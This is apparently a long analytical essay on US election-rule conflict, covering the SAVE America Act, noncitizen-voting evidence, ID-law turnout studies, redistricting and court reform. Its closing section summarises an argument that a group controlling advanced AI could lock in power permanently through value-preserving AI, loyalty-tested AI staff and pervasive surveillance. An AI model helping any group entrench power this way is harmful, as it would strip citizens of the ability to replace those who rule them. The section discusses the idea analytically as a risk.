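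It is already a crime for noncitizens to vote in federal elections, and people who register must swear that they are citizens. The bill would have required documents proving citizenship instead of that oath. Most driver's licenses do not prove citizenship, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal policy institute that opposes the bill, estimates that about 21 million citizens lack easy access to a document that does.

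In June, Senate Republicans tried twice to attach the SAVE America Act to an immigration funding package. According to Fox News' *Trump's SAVE America Act shows signs of life in the Senate*, four Republicans voted against Lindsey Graham's version, which included extra provisions Trump had demanded. Mike Lee's version, which matched the House bill, got 50 votes, and Vice President JD Vance could have supplied the 51st. So the bill had majority support, but it needed 60 votes, and too few Republicans wanted to change that rule. An overnight standoff in August also ended without passage, according to WPTV's *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act* (2026).

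Trump said in his State of the Union address that Democrats opposed the bill only because they wanted to cheat. He also claimed that Republicans would never win again without it, partly because of what Democrats would do to election rules. Townhall reported that his September post predicted they would "control the Voting Mechanisms and Systems, both Legal and otherwise".

After the midterms, supporters of the bill saw the defeat as a reason to hurry. In a column that AMAC reprinted as *SAVE Act Stalls in Senate*, Lee urged Republicans to secure elections "now". Hans von Spakovsky, a lawyer and longtime campaigner against voter fraud, predicted that Democrats would make cheating easier so they could "stay in power permanently".

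Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024 under the existing rules. John Thune denied that the failure of the Save America bill decided the 2026 election. Townhall's *John Thune Blames Influencers for Causing the Collapse of the Save America* (2026) reports that he pointed to exit polls in which Republicans lost independents by more than 30 points in several key Senate races. Independents were about a third of the electorate, so that alone reduced the Republican margin by roughly ten points. Thune had his own record to defend, but with a gap that wide, illegal votes could explain little of the result.

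### How many noncitizens vote

In 2013 Kansas began enforcing a rule like the bill's, requiring documentary proof of citizenship from new registrants. By 2016 it had suspended or canceled 31,089 applications, about 12 percent of all first-time applications. Nearly all of those applicants were citizens. In *Fish v. Kobach* (2018), the judge found that at most 39 noncitizens had got onto the state's voter rolls in 19 years. She struck down the requirement, and a federal appeals court upheld her decision in 2020.

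Other states have found similarly small numbers. Georgia's 2024 audit found 20 noncitizens among 8.2 million registered voters. Michigan compared voting records with driver's license records and found 16 apparent noncitizens among the 5.7 million people who voted in November 2024. Trump carried the state by about 80,000 votes, roughly 5,000 times that number. These counts are minimums, because such checks miss people whose citizenship records are wrong or missing, but they would have to be many times too low to matter in a statewide race.

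The best-known evidence for a much higher rate comes from a 2014 study by Jesse Richman and two colleagues, who used a large national survey to estimate that about 6 percent of noncitizens voted in 2008. Stephen Ansolabehere, Samantha Luks and Brian Schaffner, who worked on the survey, replied in 2015 that a few citizens ticking the wrong box could produce this result. If a survey includes 20,000 citizens and one in a thousand mistakenly says they are not a citizen, 20 citizens end up among a few hundred supposed noncitizens, and most of those 20 vote. Some people took the survey twice, two years apart. Among the 85 who said both times that they were not citizens, the researchers found no confirmed vote in 2010. Their reply seems convincing, and the Kansas court also rejected Richman's estimates for that state.

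Federal prosecutors looked much harder for illegal voting by noncitizens in 2026. On 2 November the Justice Department announced that over nine weeks it had charged 195 noncitizens in 25 states with voting and registration offenses, according to the column that AMAC reprinted. Some of the alleged offenses were many years old. Even if all 195 had voted in Michigan in November, they would have been about one in 25,000 of the more than 4.8 million voters there.

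### The Democrats' voting bills

Democrats proposed national election rules of their own in 2021. Their first bill, the For the People Act, passed the House that March. It would have required automatic and same-day registration, at least 15 days of early voting, mail ballots for anyone who wanted one, and independent commissions to draw congressional districts. It would also have let voters without identification sign a sworn statement instead. A second bill, named after the civil rights leader John Lewis, would have restored federal review of election changes in places with a record of discrimination. The Supreme Court had effectively ended that review in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013).

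To win over Joe Manchin, Democrats narrowed the first bill and agreed that states could require identification if they accepted many forms of it. They then combined the two bills, and Senate Republicans blocked the result on 19 January 2022. Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema supported the legislation but refused to bypass the filibuster to pass it. In both 2022 and 2026, nearly all of a party's senators supported its election bill, but the bill died because a few of them would not change the Senate's rules.

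President Joe Biden and Trump also gave similar warnings. In Atlanta eight days before the vote, Biden called new Republican state laws "Jim Crow 2.0". When a reporter asked on the day of the vote whether the coming midterms would be legitimate, he said they "easily could be" illegitimate, and that the risk rose in direct proportion to the failure to pass his reforms. Trump later argued that without his own bill the other side would cheat. Neither president allowed that his party might lose a fair election under the existing rules.

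Biden's main example was a 2021 Georgia law that required identification for mail ballots, limited drop boxes and reorganized the State Election Board. Georgia's turnout was high in 2022, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, kept his Senate seat. Turnout alone does not show how many people would have voted without the law, but the result did not resemble the near-total exclusion of Black voters under Jim Crow.

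Biden's warning about election subversion has more support. The Georgia law removed the secretary of state from the State Election Board and let the legislature choose its chair. In 2024 the board's pro-Trump majority adopted rules that critics feared would let county officials delay certification. Judges blocked the main rules before the election.

### How far identification laws change turnout

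In *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (2021), Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons followed registered and potential voters nationwide from 2008 to 2018 and compared changes in states that adopted strict identification laws with changes elsewhere. They estimated that the laws lowered turnout by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of 3.0 points to a rise of 2.8. They found no significant drop in turnout among nonwhite voters relative to white ones. The laws also had no effect on actual or perceived fraud.

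The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect that would matter in a close state. Cantoni and Pons also found that campaigns contacted nonwhite voters more often after the laws passed, which may have offset some losses. If so, the laws still burdened the parties and voters who made the extra effort.

Justin Grimmer and Jesse Yoder studied the effect of North Carolina's identification law only on voters who lacked identification, about 3 percent of the total, by comparing them with similar voters who had it. The law applied to the March 2016 primary, but a federal appeals court struck it down that July, finding that legislators had targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". Turnout among voters without identification fell by 0.7 points in the primary and by 2.6 points in November, when the law no longer applied. Perhaps some of them had not heard that the rule was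 gone.

In *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins* (2024), Grimmer and Eitan Hersh explain why such effects seldom change results. The change in a party's margin is roughly

share of voters affected × drop in their turnout × the party's lead among them

If we assume for illustration that Democrats lead by 40 points among people without identification, the North Carolina figures imply a net Democratic loss of 0.03 × 0.026 × 0.4, or about 0.03 percent of registered voters. With 7.8 million people on the state's rolls in 2024, that would be about 2,400 votes. Trump won the state that year by about 183,000 votes, so a loss of that size could not have changed the result. But Allison Riggs, a Democrat, kept her seat on the state supreme court by 734 votes, a margin smaller than the estimated loss.

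These findings do not transfer easily to the SAVE America Act, because proof of citizenship is much harder to produce than a driver's license. When Kansas required it, the state blocked about one new registration in eight. But a rule that stops many people from voting does not necessarily help the party that wrote it. The people Kansas blocked were disproportionately young and unaffiliated with a party. The act's effect on the national margin is uncertain, and it could hurt Republicans, who now rely more on people who vote irregularly.

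### Taking powers from incoming governors

In November 2016 Roy Cooper, a Democrat, defeated North Carolina's Republican governor, Pat McCrory, by about 10,000 votes. Republicans kept large majorities in the legislature. In December, two weeks before Cooper took office, they called a special session and passed two laws that McCrory signed.

One law changed who ran elections. Until then, the governor had appointed the five members of the state elections board, three of them from the governor's party, which also had a majority on each county board. The law replaced the state board with an eight-member board, four from each party, and split the county boards evenly too. A Republican would chair the state board in even-numbered years, when the state holds its main elections. The other law required the state senate to confirm Cooper's cabinet and cut the number of state employees he could hire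 and fire at will from 1,500 to 425.

David Lewis, a Republican leader in the state House, conceded that Republicans might have moved more slowly if McCrory had won, though he said much of it would have happened anyway. Republicans also pointed out that Democrats had taken powers from Jim Gardner, a Republican elected lieutenant governor in 1988, but that case did not involve control of elections.

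A three-judge state court struck down the new elections board in March 2017 but upheld the senate's power to confirm the cabinet. The legislature then created a similar board, which the state supreme court struck down 4–3 in *Cooper v. Berger* (2018) because it kept the governor from seeing that the laws were faithfully executed. In November 2018 voters rejected, by a wide margin, a constitutional amendment to create a board split evenly between the parties.

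There is a good case in principle for an evenly split board, since neither party could run elections alone. But Republicans had left the old system in place while McCrory benefited from it. In December 2024, weeks before losing their veto-proof supermajority, they gave the power to appoint the board to the newly elected Republican state auditor. The courts let the change take effect in May 2025, and the auditor appointed three Republicans and two Democrats. Republicans had apparently objected less to partisan control of the board than to Democratic control.

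Wisconsin followed a similar course in 2018, after the Democrat Tony Evers narrowly beat Governor Scott Walker and another Democrat, Josh Kaul, won the attorney general's office. In December, before leaving office, Walker signed laws passed by the Republican legislature that limited early voting to the two weeks before an election, although Madison and Milwaukee had offered much more. The laws also required Kaul to get legislators' approval before settling many lawsuits, and Evers to get it before withdrawing the state from a suit against Obama's health insurance law.

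Scott Fitzgerald, who led the Republican state senators, said he was worried that Evers would bring in a liberal agenda. That was a fear of losing policies, since the party's own district map protected its control of the legislature. As in North Carolina, Republicans used the weeks before a handover to keep what they could. They didn't have to believe they faced permanent defeat to see the advantage in doing so.

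A federal judge blocked the early-voting limit in January 2019, but in 2020 an appeals court reversed the ruling he had relied on. The state supreme court upheld most of the package in 2019 and 2020. In June 2025 the same court, now with a liberal majority, ruled unanimously that legislators could not control the attorney general's settlements in two broad groups of cases. By then the restriction had bound Kaul for more than six years, so a law can serve its purpose for a term or more before courts reject it.

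### Federal action since 2025

The Constitution lets the states and Congress, not the president, set the rules for congressional elections, but Trump has tried to use executive orders to make changes that Congress would not pass. In March 2025 he ordered a federal commission to require proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form, and a federal judge permanently blocked the change that October.

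The Justice Department also demanded complete voter lists from the states, including private details such as birth dates. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the department had sued 30 states and Washington, D.C., and that judges had thrown out most of the suits. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on the demands when it rejected the one for Michigan's data, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* (2026).

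Eighteen states had fully cooperated. On 9 October Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the policy of checking the lists against immigration databases and found that it had removed citizens from their states' rolls, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*. The Supreme Court had let states use the Homeland Security database themselves. That had little effect on the midterms because federal law bars most states from removing voters en masse so close to an election, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

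The mail ballot order of March 2026 was the more immediate threat. It directed the Postal Service to refuse ballots for anyone not on a list supplied by the state. Truthout's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s Mail Ballot Restrictions From Taking Effect in 2026* (2026) reports that a judge in Boston blocked the order in June, but the Supreme Court lifted her injunction in August because the Postal Service had not yet issued its rules. The justices split six to three along ideological lines, according to Hindustan Times' *US Supreme Court blocks President Trump's mail-in ballot curbs* (2026).

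The Postal Service published its final rules almost at once, and the Boston judge blocked them too. A second judge, Carl Nichols, a Trump nominee, found that the service had no authority to refuse the ballots, according to WYSO's *A second judge blocks Trump's mail voting restrictions* (2026). On 14 September the Supreme Court kept the rules blocked, with only Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas publicly dissenting. Some states had already begun mailing ballots.

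The ruling did not settle whether the rules are legal. The majority wrote that the government was unlikely to win, but Brett Kavanaugh thought there was "at least a fair prospect" that the Postal Service had the authority to issue them. He agreed to block the rules because election officials had no time to comply. The administration could therefore try again before 2028, when officials might have enough time.

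On 28 January 2026 the FBI searched the elections hub of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, for records of the 2020 vote. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (2026) reports that agents took more than 650 boxes and that the bureau assigned about 260 analysts to check records. Several counts had confirmed Biden's victory in Georgia, and after ten months prosecutors had charged nobody.

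On 24 November a state judge ordered the county to give digital copies of the records to the State Election Board, whose conservative majority has been looking into the 2020 election for years. The county appealed. John Fervier, the board's chair, opposes the effort, calling it a "waste of time, money and resources". Democrats' victories in Georgia may soon change the board's membership, so the majority may have little time to use any records it gets.

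As some Democrats had warned, the administration tried to change the rules before November. The attempt failed, though the August ruling briefly left mail voting in doubt weeks before the first ballots went out.

### Certifying the November results

Officials certify an election by formally declaring the count complete. Local boards once treated this as routine paperwork, but since 2020 some members have refused to sign. Before the midterms, *TPM’s Comprehensive Guide To How Senate Swing States Certify Their Elections* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) described how officials might obstruct certification after a Democratic victory.

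State laws require officials to certify election results and give them little room to refuse. *How Elections Are Certified in Battleground States* (Karalunas, 2024) describes safeguards for when someone refuses. In 2022, for example, a judge ordered supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, to certify after they missed the deadline. The state later prosecuted two of them, and one pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

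Republican representatives in six Colorado counties refused to certify the 2026 results (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). Those in Boulder County complained that the state's audit, which compares a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count, covered only races won by wide margins, and that the board could not check things like signature verification. One of them, David Brown, said he was not claiming any wrongdoing. An audit of a close race would be a reasonable request, but the refusals did not prevent certification, which needs only a majority of each county board. The state made its results official on 27 November.

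Officials elsewhere certified without much trouble. Michigan's state board, which has two members from each party, voted unanimously to certify major Democratic victories. A former Republican state senator had asked it to audit voting machines first, but he acknowledged that he had no evidence of altered votes and could get none without inspecting the machines, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results* (2026). Pennsylvania's counties had all finished certifying by 24 November, a day after a deadline they often miss slightly, according to WPSU's *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results* (2026).

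Democrats raised suspicions too. Nicole Locklin, who trailed the Republican congressman Mario Diaz-Balart by 1,702 votes in Florida, refused to concede and said her election-night lead had "vanished from the count without explanation". WLRN's *Democrat Nicole Locklin will not concede to in FL-26 race* (2026) reported that the Associated Press said it had briefly shown a wrong total because of a data entry error. Locklin asked for public records and threatened to sue for them, which the rules allow. But she first reacted to an unexplained change much as many Republicans did in 2020.

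### Whether small effects lower the stakes

The research gives both parties reason to worry less about voter identification laws. A rule that moves a few thousand votes in a large state cannot create a permanent majority, and Democrats have won repeatedly in states with strict identification rules. Voting fraud by noncitizens affects even fewer votes.

Control over the count differs from rules about who can vote because officials or judges can reject ballots after they know the result. In North Carolina's 2024 supreme court race, the losing Republican, Jefferson Griffin, asked courts to throw out more than 65,000 ballots, mostly because of gaps in registration records. Republican-majority state courts accepted part of his argument, but in May 2025 a federal judge appointed by Trump ordered the state to certify the Democratic incumbent, Allison Riggs, as the winner. Griffin needed a net gain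 of only 735 votes, so a ruling that rejected fairly few ballots could have decided who sat on the court that hears challenges to the state's maps and election laws. The fear of losing control of election offices is therefore better founded than the fear of noncitizen voting or of identification checks.

Most voters do not follow this research. A May 2026 poll by Rasmussen Reports, cited in Freedom Bunker's *Voter ID Laws Win Big In Midterms Despite Blue Wave* (2026), found that 52 percent of likely voters thought noncitizens were probably on their state's rolls illegally. The poll did not measure how many noncitizens they thought were registered, and even a handful would make them right. But when a politician says fraud is deciding elections, about half of likely voters are ready to believe part of it. Thune complained that "a paid influencer world" had turned the SAVE America Act into a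 source of clicks and donations by attacking Republican senators, which suggests that some people who spread the alarm also profit from it.

Senators deciding whether to end the filibuster before the other party does weigh the gain from their own bills against the loss from the other side's later ones. If they overestimate the effects of every election law by the same factor, the gain and the loss grow in proportion and their decision stays the same. It changes if they believe their own law would keep the other party out of power, because they would then expect no later loss. Trump made this kind of claim when he predicted a landslide after the SAVE America Act, and the evidence on turnout and noncitizen voting gives it almost no support.

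Fear that the other side would lock in power was enough to pass election bills in the House in 2021, 2022 and 2026, and Trump could issue orders without needing to persuade Congress. In the Senate, supporters also had to convince a few members that the danger justified ending the filibuster, and they failed. Each failed attempt still made the next one easier to defend. Republicans had traditionally opposed national voting rules, but Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, said that with the SAVE America Act many of them had moved from arguing about whether to nationalize elections to arguing about how. He thought this would make the conversation "much easier to have" for Democrats when they next hold power.

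## What slows or stops the retaliation

After the midterms, Democrats disagreed about whether to keep redrawing congressional maps. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland said it would not be smart to "just, unilaterally, put our weapons down". Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey said she was not interested in a new map, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania said a new map was not on the agenda for now (ABC News, *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps*, 2026).

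Moore argued for ending hardball by answering it in kind until it no longer brings an advantage. The opposing prescription is anti-hardball, David Pozen's term for reforms that make hardball by either side less likely. Retaliation may confirm the fear it responds to, and one-sided restraint may reward an opponent who does not reciprocate.

### Answering in kind

The case for retaliation is that it deters, since a party gains little by breaking a rule if the other side will reliably do the same to it later. In *Recap*, a summary of a seminar with Mark Tushnet, Friedman adds that tit-for-tat may even make politics more stable, as long as the retaliating party can make clear that it is responding to the other's first move.

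Retaliation is hard to stop because the parties seldom agree on what the first move was. Tushnet declined to look for the first case of modern hardball because he suspected it would be very difficult to identify. In *Hardball vs. Beanball*, Jed Shugerman notes that each side can list its own grievances and decide how much weight to give them.

Game theorists have modeled the damage such confusion does. Suppose two players each copy what they think the other did last, and each occasionally mistakes a fair move for a foul or a foul for a fair move. One mistake starts a feud in which they take turns punishing each other. The feud lasts until another mistake, which is as likely to leave both breaking the rules at once as to restore peace. Over the long run each player breaks the rules half the time, however rare the mistakes are. They do much better if each occasionally lets an offense pass.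 Such mistakes are probably common in American politics, since partisans in surveys greatly overestimate how many rules their opponents would break.

California answered Texas's new map with one meant to gain Democrats five seats, the same number Republicans sought in Texas, and gave it an end date. This was about as clear as retaliation can be, but Republicans in other states later passed new maps anyway.

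Retaliation can at least produce a balance. In *Reflecting on the 2020 Redistricting Cycle*, Krislov found that the maps drawn after the 2020 census were close to even between the parties nationally because both had gerrymandered. But electoral competition fell, so the balance helped the parties more than it helped voters in districts that one party was now sure to win.

### Taking the weapon from both sides

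Pozen describes anti-hardball as the rules that both parties would choose if neither knew which of them would be in power. He suspects that most politically engaged people, asked to design a redistricting system on those terms, would choose a nonpartisan or bipartisan commission. In practice the parties do know who is in power, and the first to give up partisan map-drawing can put itself at a disadvantage. The Downballot calculates that before the 2026 elections 44 percent of House districts were in states whose maps favored Republicans by design, and 26 percent were in states whose maps favored Democrats. The Democratic figure would have been about 14 percent if California, which has about 12 percent of all districts, had not suspended its commission.

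LeRoy (2024), in *Mutually Assured Democracy*, argues that reform in single states has stalled because, as the parties grow further apart, voters become less willing to hand seats to their state's minority party while the other side keeps its own gerrymanders. Colorado's voters seem to have reasoned this way in November 2026, when they rejected Amendment 86, which would have required the state's independent commission and its supreme court to approve any new map drawn between censuses. According to CBS News' *Colorado voters reject Amendment 86 to clarify congressional redistricting process*, a conservative group had proposed the amendment after Democrats tried to get around the commission, and opponents said it would stop Colorado from countering Republican maps elsewhere.

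Voters do not always take an extra seat when their party offers one. On the same day, voters in Missouri, which Donald Trump had carried easily, rejected a map designed to give Republicans another seat. The poor Republican mood that autumn may have contributed to the result.

Pozen's answer to the problem of going first is that a party may need to threaten hardball to get anti-hardball. In 2018 he thought Republicans would have no interest in changing how justices are appointed while they held the Senate and the presidency. But if Democrats seemed about to win both and were seriously discussing court-packing, Republicans might accept a neutral appointment system to prevent it.

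In 1911 Britain's Liberal government wanted to end the House of Lords' power to veto bills, and King George V had promised to create enough Liberal peers to outvote the Conservative majority there. In August the Lords gave way by 131 votes to 114, so the king never had to create the peers. The Parliament Act replaced the veto with a power to delay most bills for about two years, which is still in force with a shorter delay. The threat of new peers worked because the Liberals had just won an election on the issue and could plainly carry it out.

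American court-packing threats have never been very credible, since Democrats could not even agree to change the filibuster when they last held power, and the threats gave Trump an argument for acting first. Pozen also notes that a party loses leverage if it admits it is making a threat only to get a compromise. But if it hides this intention, its opponents cannot tell it apart from a party that wants to pack the Court.

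### Who draws the maps

An independent commission lowers the gain from winning a legislature just before a redraw, because the winners no longer choose their own districts. The design matters, and the Campaign Legal Center (2018) recommends commissions for every state but accepts that no single model suits them all. California's has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party, and a map needs at least three votes from each group. New York's has an even number of members, appointed mostly by party leaders. It deadlocked in 2022, the Democratic legislature drew its own map, and the state's highest court struck that map down. Virginia's commission of eight legislators and eight citizens deadlocked in 2021 and left the job to the state supreme court. If a commission has no way to break a tie, the party that expects to do better in the legislature or the courts can refuse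 to agree.

Commissions are also hard to create in the states that most need them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that voters may use ballot initiatives to take congressional redistricting away from their legislature. Pozen points out that this helps most in the eighteen states where voters can amend the state constitution without the legislature. Texas and North Carolina, which both redrew their maps in 2025, are not among them. In 2010, Florida voters banned maps drawn to favor a party, but they left the legislature in charge of drawing them, and in 2026 the state adopted a map targeting four Democrats.

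A legislature may offer neutral mapmaking when it expects to lose control of the maps. In 2023 Wisconsin's Republicans passed a plan to have nonpartisan staff draw the maps, and the Democratic governor, Tony Evers, vetoed it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *State Legislative Update*. Liberals had taken control of the state supreme court that August and were likely to throw out the Republicans' gerrymander. Evers said he did not trust the legislature to oversee the staff. Democrats had wanted a neutral process for years, but by then they could expect to gain more from a court ruling than from the Republicans' plan.

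A national ban on partisan congressional maps would bind both parties, so neither would have to stop drawing them first. The *Redistricting Reform Act of 2021* and the Senate's *Redistricting Reform Act of 2025*, neither of which became law, would have required independent commissions for congressional maps and exempted states that already had suitable ones. Hakeem Jeffries has not said how the ban he has promised for 2027 would define a partisan map or who would enforce it. Shorman reports that he also said Democrats would not "unilaterally disarm" if Republicans kept redrawing maps.

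Such a ban would formally treat both parties alike, but Republicans would lose more from it because more of the existing gerrymanders are theirs. That makes 60 Senate votes unlikely. The Downballot describes two ways around this. Democrats could threaten enough new maps to make Republicans want a ban too, or they could win the presidency in 2028 and pass one without Republican votes. The second would require ending or bypassing the filibuster, and Republicans would have reason to call that hardball. When the House passed a voting rights bill in 2021, Representative Jim Jordan said it was about "Democrats consolidating their political power".

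### Laws that bind one state only if others join

A state can avoid going first by making its reform depend on other states. Maryland tried this in 2017, when its Democratic legislature passed a bill to create a nonpartisan redistricting commission only if New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Virginia and North Carolina all adopted a similar process. Concessions in the other states were meant to offset any seats Maryland's Democrats lost, HuffPost explained. Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican who wanted Maryland to reform on its own, called the bill "a smoke screen" and vetoed it (Gaines 2017, *Hogan vetoes Democrats' solution to gerrymandering, vows further efforts at reform*).

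The record suggests he had a point. The bill had passed the Senate by 30 votes to 16 and the House by 87 to 51, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Independent Congressional Redistricting Commission* (2017). Both majorities exceeded the three-fifths needed to override a veto, but in April 2018 all 45 senators who voted on an override opposed it.

Requiring five partners also made the bill very unlikely to take effect. If each of the five independently had a 70 percent chance of joining, all of them would join only about 17 percent of the time. A legislature can vote for such a bill at little risk, so its vote is weak evidence that it wants reform.

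LeRoy and Krislov propose redistricting agreements that could involve as few as two states whose gerrymanders roughly cancel out. In LeRoy's version, the two states either adopt matching commissions simultaneously or share one. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts between states, but courts have enforced this only for agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government or other states. LeRoy argues that a redistricting agreement would do neither. To stop a later legislature from leaving, he would have each state join by amending its constitution, which in nearly every state requires voters' approval.

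An agreement between two states is the most promising way to deal with the fear of going first, though no pair of states has tried it. Putting the agreement in state constitutions would protect it less than it might seem. California's redistricting commission was in the state constitution too, and voters suspended it within three months of Texas's new map. But an agreement would at least make clear what counts as a breach and who committed it, which tit-for-tat does not.

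### Regular appointments to the Supreme Court

The usual proposal for reducing hardball over the Supreme Court is to appoint a new justice every two years for an eighteen-year term. Every president would then fill two of the nine seats per term. A party would have to win at least three presidential elections in eighteen years to appoint a majority, and nobody would gain by timing a retirement. At present, the number of justices a president appoints depends on luck and on senators' tactics. Jimmy Carter appointed none in four years, while Trump appointed three in his first term.

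The Constitution lets judges serve "during good Behaviour", but Pozen thinks Congress might be able to create eighteen-year terms for Supreme Court justices by ordinary law if they then moved to some senior status. He also expects the plan would be hard to reverse once it had started. President Joe Biden endorsed eighteen-year terms in July 2024, and Democrats have introduced several bills to create them, but none has passed either house.

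Republicans have reason to distrust the transition to term limits. Clarence Thomas and John Roberts, the two longest-serving members of the Court as of September 2026, are both Republican appointees. If the longest-serving justices had to leave first, starting in 2029, a Democratic president elected in 2028 could turn a 6–3 Republican majority into a 5–4 Democratic one by 2031. Court-packing would give Democrats a majority two years sooner.

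In December 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Peter Welch proposed a constitutional amendment that avoided this by letting sitting justices stay for life and applying fixed terms only to new ones. Manchin left the Senate the next month, and the proposal lapsed. On the Republican side, Ted Cruz introduced an amendment in 2021 to fix the Court at nine seats, which also did not advance. Each party has thus proposed the half of a bargain that it already favored. Andy Craig's plan would combine the two halves in an amendment, but only after one side had won and packed the Court.

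The schedule also depends on the Senate voting on nominees. A hostile majority could leave a seat empty, as one did in 2016, although the seat would lose value as its term ran out. Some of the bills would let a nominee take office if the Senate failed to act in time.

### Rules that take effect later

Delaying when a rule change takes effect works because the party making the change does not know who will be in office by then. Suppose whichever party is in office wins the next election 60 percent of the time. After two elections, the party that passed a law has a 52 percent chance of being in power, and after three, about 50 percent. The party then has little to gain by tilting the rule toward whoever governs, because the rule is nearly as likely to help the party's opponents.

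The Twenty-second Amendment, which limits presidents to two elected terms, worked somewhat like this. A Republican Congress proposed it in 1947, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections, and exempted the sitting president, the Democrat Harry Truman. The first president it barred from running again was a Republican, Dwight Eisenhower.

In *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, Rogers and Bisarya want to stop what they call one-time majorities from changing the basic rules of competition before voters have judged those majorities under the old rules. Sweden and the Netherlands require two successive parliaments to pass a constitutional amendment, with an election in between. For ordinary laws affecting certain basic rights, ten members of Sweden's parliament can force a twelve-month pause, which only a five-sixths majority can override. Rogers and Bisarya prefer pauses to vetoes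 because a pause gives the opposition time to rouse the public without letting it stop an elected government from governing.

A short delay can help an opposition resist a government's plans. Poland's Senate, which the opposition controlled from 2019, can hold a bill for thirty days. In spring 2020 it used all thirty when the Law and Justice government tried to switch that May's presidential election to postal voting. The government also faced a revolt by one of its coalition partners, and the vote did not take place until the summer. In Colombia, opponents of President Álvaro Uribe had no such power, so they slowed his plans by exploiting procedural loopholes. During the delay, support for one of his referendums fell from 81 to 46 percent. Rogers and Bisarya approve of the result but warn that would-be autocrats use the same tactics, and they prefer clear rules for delay.

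When only some states require delay, it can slow the retaliation without slowing the move that provoked it. Virginia's requirement of two votes with an election between them worked as intended and defeated the Democrats' retaliatory map in 2026. Texas, which had no such rule, had passed its own map within weeks.

Delaying when a rule takes effect also doesn't help if the rule always favors the same party. A voting law that falls hardest on one party's supporters will help the other party whenever it starts. Fear can also make delay less effective, because a party that expects to lose every future election has no doubt about who will govern in ten years. It should be eager for rules that restrain whoever is in power, but it will care little about rules that start only after its opponents have had time to entrench themselves.

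### Courts as insurance

Some parties that expect to lose have created restraints that also bind themselves. Tom Ginsburg, a law professor at the University of Chicago, explains this as a form of insurance in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party that expects to govern indefinitely has no use for a strong independent court, but a party that may soon be out of power can use one to challenge the winners. In return, it must accept the court's limits whenever it governs.

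South Korea is one of his main cases. The ruling party and the opposition negotiated the 1987 constitution before a presidential election that any of three leading politicians might have won. The constitution created a Constitutional Court of nine judges, with the president, the legislature and the chief justice each choosing three. In 2004 that court restored a liberal president whom the legislature had impeached, and in 2017 and 2025 it removed conservative presidents.

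Two opposite changes to Mexico's courts fit the theory. In 1994 President Ernesto Zedillo, whose party had governed since 1929 but was weakening, gave the Supreme Court the power to strike down laws at the request of a third of either legislative chamber. His party lost the presidency six years later. In 2024 the Morena party, which had no strong rival, used its two-thirds majorities to replace appointed judges with elected ones.

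The theory is worse at explaining the Federalists in 1801 and Poland's Civic Platform in 2015, who both tried to fill the courts with their own appointees. One difference is timing, since Korea's negotiators did not know who would win, so a neutral court was the safest choice for all of them. The Federalists had already lost, and Civic Platform was fairly sure that it would. A party in that position wants friendly judges more than neutral ones, because the courts will be restraining its opponents' government.

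Retaliation is also harder when a party needs its opponents' votes. Korea's parties had to agree with each other, while the Federalists and Civic Platform could act with a simple majority. In December 2024, with Poland and Hungary in mind, Germany's main parties wrote the Constitutional Court's size and its judges' twelve-year terms into the constitution, which required two-thirds of both chambers. None of them could expect to control the court alone. Two months later, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats lost their combined two-thirds majority.

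A party that protects the courts as insurance against losing power benefits only if the next government respects them. The political scientist Maria Popova compared Russia and Ukraine in *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012) and found that judges gave in to politicians more in Ukraine, where elections were more competitive. A Ukrainian government that feared losing wanted immediate help from the judges and had little reason to expect its successors to leave the courts alone. Strong competition therefore seems to protect courts mainly where parties already trust each other to obey them, and claims that an election is the last chance to stop the other side weaken that trust.

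The United States meets some of these conditions. Its parties take turns in office, and a constitutional amendment needs votes from both. But Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices, so Republicans already have a court they like and no reason to make concessions for a neutral one. They would have a reason if Democrats won the presidency in 2028, kept Congress and had the votes to end the filibuster. Democrats, though, would then have to accept a court that neither party controls when they could have one of their own.

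## Whether forecasts of AI-enabled lock-in could feed the same cycle

Neutral courts, shared commissions and delayed rules restrain parties that expect to keep alternating in office. Some writers on artificial intelligence think advanced systems could end this alternation permanently through AI-enabled lock-in, in which a group uses its control of advanced AI to keep power indefinitely. If politicians came to believe that the other party might be that group, the forecast could affect them much as predictions of one-party rule have, and it would include a better explanation of why the losers could never return.

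### How rule could become permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest argument that lock-in is possible. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, people could build an institution that pursued a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

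Their argument starts with how an institution could preserve its founders' views. The people who wrote a constitution cannot tell later generations what they would have thought about a new problem, but a stored AI system that had studied their views could. Copies in many places would protect that system from accidents. The institution would also need loyal staff. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but the institution's managers could test AI systems in simulated crises, reset them when their values drifted, and let many copies vote on hard cases. Finally, an institution that already had uncontested military and economic dominance could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

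They also review why governments have fallen. Foreign powers intervene, leaders grow old and die, new technologies change what people value, and soldiers or officials change sides. Some of the same causes ended the long exclusions in the American South and in Hungary. If AI did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, far fewer people could defect from a regime.

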